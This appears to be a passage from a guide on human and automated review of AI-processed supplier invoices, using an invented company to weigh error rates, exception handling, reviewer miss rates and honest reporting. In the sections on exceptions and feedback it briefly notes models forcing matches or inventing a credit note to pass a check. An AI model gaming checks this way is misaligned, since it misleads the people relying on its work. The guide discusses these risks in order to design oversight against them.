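A 1% chance of a wrong bank account justifies a phone call to the supplier, but the same chance of a misread term doesn't justify reading the contract. For the invoice with the discount, the company does better to read it first, before the discount expires, than to accept the risk.

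Suppose the second model flags 60 of the 120 misread terms and 40 correct invoices. It passes the other 1,400 invoices, of which 60, or 4.3%, are wrong. That is above the 2.8% threshold, so people should read all 1,500 invoices, including those the second model passed. This takes about 290 hours and costs $22,500 a month. If each error would cost $600, it prevents losses of about $65,000. If the second model missed only 24 of the 120 errors, about 1.8% of the invoices it passed would be wrong, and the company could release those invoices unread.

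If all 19 other errors are among the remaining 8,500 invoices, only 0.22% of those invoices are wrong. Reading all 8,500 would cost $127,500 to prevent losses of about $10,000, so the company should release them.

The value of *p* has to come from error rates measured in tests on each kind of invoice. The model's confidence is a poor substitute. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) points out that the likelihood a language model assigns to its words is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct.

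If the company isn't sure of *p*, it is safer to assume a high value. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the time that others later spend on the missed errors, while a worker who believes they are ten times more common loses about seven. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures than when he gave it the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved only one AI model and no people.

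The amount of human review needed also depends on how well the company can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Who resolves an exception

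The person who resolves an exception needs access to the source record and the authority to keep the payment on hold. The company should also decide in advance what evidence closes each kind of exception:

| Exception | Who resolves it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The billed quantity exceeds the warehouse's count | Buyer | A recount or a corrected invoice |
| Possible duplicate | Accounts clerk | A separate delivery behind each invoice |
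| New bank details | Buyer | A call to a number already on file |
| Missing approval | The manager or director with that authority | An entry in the approval system for that invoice and amount |
| Disputed contract term | Contract manager or lawyer | The clause and its amendments in the signed version |

The workflow can collect these documents and suggest an explanation, but the model that made the error should not close the exception alone. A model that misread a clause may misread it again and conclude that the check was wrong. It could also force a match, as models did in AccountingBench.

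If a check could not run, the exception should stay open. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives an AI reviewer instructions that are also sensible for people. The reviewer must report any requirement it could not check as "unverified" and never assume that the work is right. Before passing anything, it must also make sure that it has not relied on a weaker test that a wrong answer could pass, or repeated the agent's own mistake.

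The estimate of 31 remaining errors assumes that staff correct every error the checks find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food assistance payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. At that rate, another 74 of the 369 errors the invented company finds would remain, bringing the total to about 105. The 80% is assumed, not measured, but the example shows why a corrected invoice has to go through the checks again.

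In the simulation, reviewers still spend time on corrections that fail, and a fifth of the flags are false alarms. The study also tested a lower AI detection rate than its standard assumptions. At that rate, 25 jurisdictions reached their error target when they combined review of flagged cases with ordinary review, compared with 17 when they reviewed only flagged cases. Ordinary review can find errors that the AI never flags, so the company has a reason to keep sampling invoices that passed every check.

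### Sending a failure back to the model

A company can let the model try to repair its work if the failure message contains useful facts. In the coding tests reported in *BOBA*, naming the failed tests once helped as much as about three rounds of insisting that something was wrong. Restarting the agent on the same work without any message did not help.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends reporting where the failure occurred, the observed result and the expected result. Giving these facts in ordinary prose worked nearly as well as using a structured format. When the models received raw error messages, allowing eight calls instead of four did not improve success. With the fuller feedback, one model continued to improve through six calls. The main experiment used two models on 50 text-based games, so its numbers may not apply to accounting.

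Feedback can also encourage a model to force a pass, and in FinBalance it made models worse at naming contradictions in the documents. For the short delivery, "the entry is $600 too high" gives the model a target that it could reach with an invented credit note. A better message is:

"The quantity check failed because the entry uses 400 cartons and the warehouse counted 350. Correct the entry from the source documents, or report that you can't explain the difference."

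This message identifies the disputed fact and gives the model an acceptable way to stop. After one attempt, software should run all the checks again, including any the message didn't mention, and compare the records for unrelated changes. If the invoice still fails, it goes to a person with the original failure. If the model succeeds, the log should still count the first attempt as an error, or the company will underestimate how often the workflow goes wrong.

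### How many errors do human reviewers catch?

The result is sensitive to the assumption that a person misses only 10% of misread terms, which experiments suggest is optimistic. Companies nevertheless depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Human review has failed at professional firms and in court. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, refers to well-known accounting firms whose reviewers missed citations to nonexistent sources in material the firms published. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who filed them nor the trial court had caught citations to nonexistent cases, and the court had relied on those cases in its order.

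*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant legal experiment, in which 66 law students reviewed debt collection cases that the defendants had not contested. For each legal requirement, such as proof of the date of the last payment, students decided whether the creditor's documents were sufficient. About half saw recommendations from an AI assistant, with links to the passages it relied on.

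Students with AI were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Based on the published rates, students without AI caught about 67 of 89 defects (75%), and those with AI caught about 75 (84%). Students with AI corrected most of its mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation where students without AI had judged correctly.

Real court reviewers work under worse conditions than the students did. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while attorneys at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases spend about four. Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 requests, none of which the court had rejected, and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

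People are much worse at catching errors when the work already appears to have passed a check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed a set of basic checks. The researchers had warned the programmers that these checks didn't cover every requirement. The programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 errors, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

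Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups were small. More experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the invented company, this suggests that subject knowledge and enough time matter more than familiarity with AI, and that a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to release a payment.

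*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians missed even more errors, catching only about a quarter to a third of the mistakes planted in AI-drafted messages to patients and a similar share of the omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewers can find omissions in legal drafts only by redoing the research.

If reviewers missed the company's 120 misread terms at these rates, the totals would be:

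| Reviewers | Share missed | Errors remaining in all |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed for the example | 10% | 31 |
| Law students with AI recommendations | 16% | 38 |
| Law students without AI | 25% | 49 |
| Programmers, after the code passed basic checks | 61% | 92 |
| Physicians reading AI-drafted messages | 67–75% | 99–109 |

These tasks differ too much from contract review to predict the company's result. But the last two rows show more errors remaining than the 79 left by the second model alone, so the company can't assume that a person is the better reader. In a test of legal invoice review, *Better Bill GPT* (2025) found that language models were more accurate than human reviewers and 50 to 80 times faster. The paper suggests that fatigue may have contributed to the reviewers' errors. The company should test its own reviewers with planted errors before relying on the 10% figure.

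#### When errors are rare

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that miss rates rose and false alarms fell as target items became less common. In one experiment where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but there it increased the miss rate because most people made the same mistake. If several people check an invoice, one objection should therefore be enough to hold the payment.

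The effect is well known outside AI. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites work by Wolfe and colleagues, who found it in visual searches and among newly trained airport screeners.

After the automatic checks, 0.79% of the company's invoices are wrong, so a reviewer who read all 10,000 would see about one error in every 127. Among the 1,500 invoices that depend on a contract, the rate is 8% before the second model's check, so concentrating on them saves time and lets reviewers see errors more often. Planting errors among them would raise the rate further, but reviewers would probably also flag more correct invoices.

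A warning may help only briefly. In the programming experiment, people fixed 50% of hidden errors in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 9% (one of 11) when a correct task came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is so small. Still, an annual training session is unlikely to keep reviewers alert all year.

#### When reviewers trust AI too little

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice because it is based on AI. Gies Business (2026) describes research in which auditors did this when they felt that AI threatened the value of their skills. In experiments on this kind of aversion reported by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors largely ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. A reviewer with this aversion might check the model's entries carefully but dismiss a correct flag from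 the second model. The company should therefore require evidence to clear a flag as well as to approve an invoice.

### Does it help to read the source first?

A reviewer can read the contract before seeing the model's answer, as in a compliance test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this order. On 122 questions where a model had low confidence, showing people the model's two leading answers made them much more accurate on the questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it got wrong. This difference did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

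Other results suggest that seeing AI's work early can help. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports a trial with about 100 law students. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used AI from the start and the other used it only as a final editor. Students who used AI to combine legal sources did that task 50% to 70% better, and they still did better on a later analysis without AI. When all the students then used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

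The Minnesota trial measured the quality of students' work, not how many AI errors they caught. Students in the study by Worledge and colleagues also did better when they could see the AI's recommendations, but those recommendations pointed them directly to the relevant passages. Neither study compared reading the source first with reading the AI's answer first.

Forcing people to form their own view also has drawbacks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that mandatory verification can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a wrong first opinion. The paper doesn't assume that results from other fields will carry over to accountants. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments that may provide direct evidence on auditors, including one on their judgment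 in a later task.

For contract terms, the best compromise is probably to have the reviewer find the relevant clause and write down the amount before seeing the model's. If the two differ, the reviewer opens the passages the model cited and explains the difference. The reviewer still benefits from the citations but is less likely to copy a mistake. The company can test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same planted errors, showing one group the model's answer first and the other the contract first.

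### What the company can report

Suppose the controller finishes all these checks for October and then has people redo 59 randomly chosen invoices from source records. They find no errors. The company could truthfully report:

- "Software compared all 10,000 of October's supplier invoices with our orders, delivery counts and approval records, and our staff read the contract behind each of the 1,500 invoices whose amount depended on one."
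- "Our staff then rechecked 59 randomly chosen invoices against source records and found no errors, which is evidence that the error rate is below about 5%, but not that every invoice was correct."

It could not truthfully report:

- "Independent checks confirmed that we paid every October invoice correctly."

The statement about the 10,000 invoices describes work that the company can prove from its logs. It would be false if the warehouse's file had failed to load for four days, no matter how few errors resulted. The statement about the sample gives the result and its limit, which comes from the sample-size formula. A clean sample doesn't support the claim that every payment was correct, and the company estimates that about 31 invoices are still wrong.

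The company could also publish that estimate, but writing "99.7% of our invoices are correct" would make it look like a measurement. The estimate depends on the assumptions that reviewers miss 10% of misread terms and that staff correct every error they find. If reviewers missed 25%, 49 errors would remain, so the company should state the assumed miss rate beside the figure and say whether it has tested that rate.
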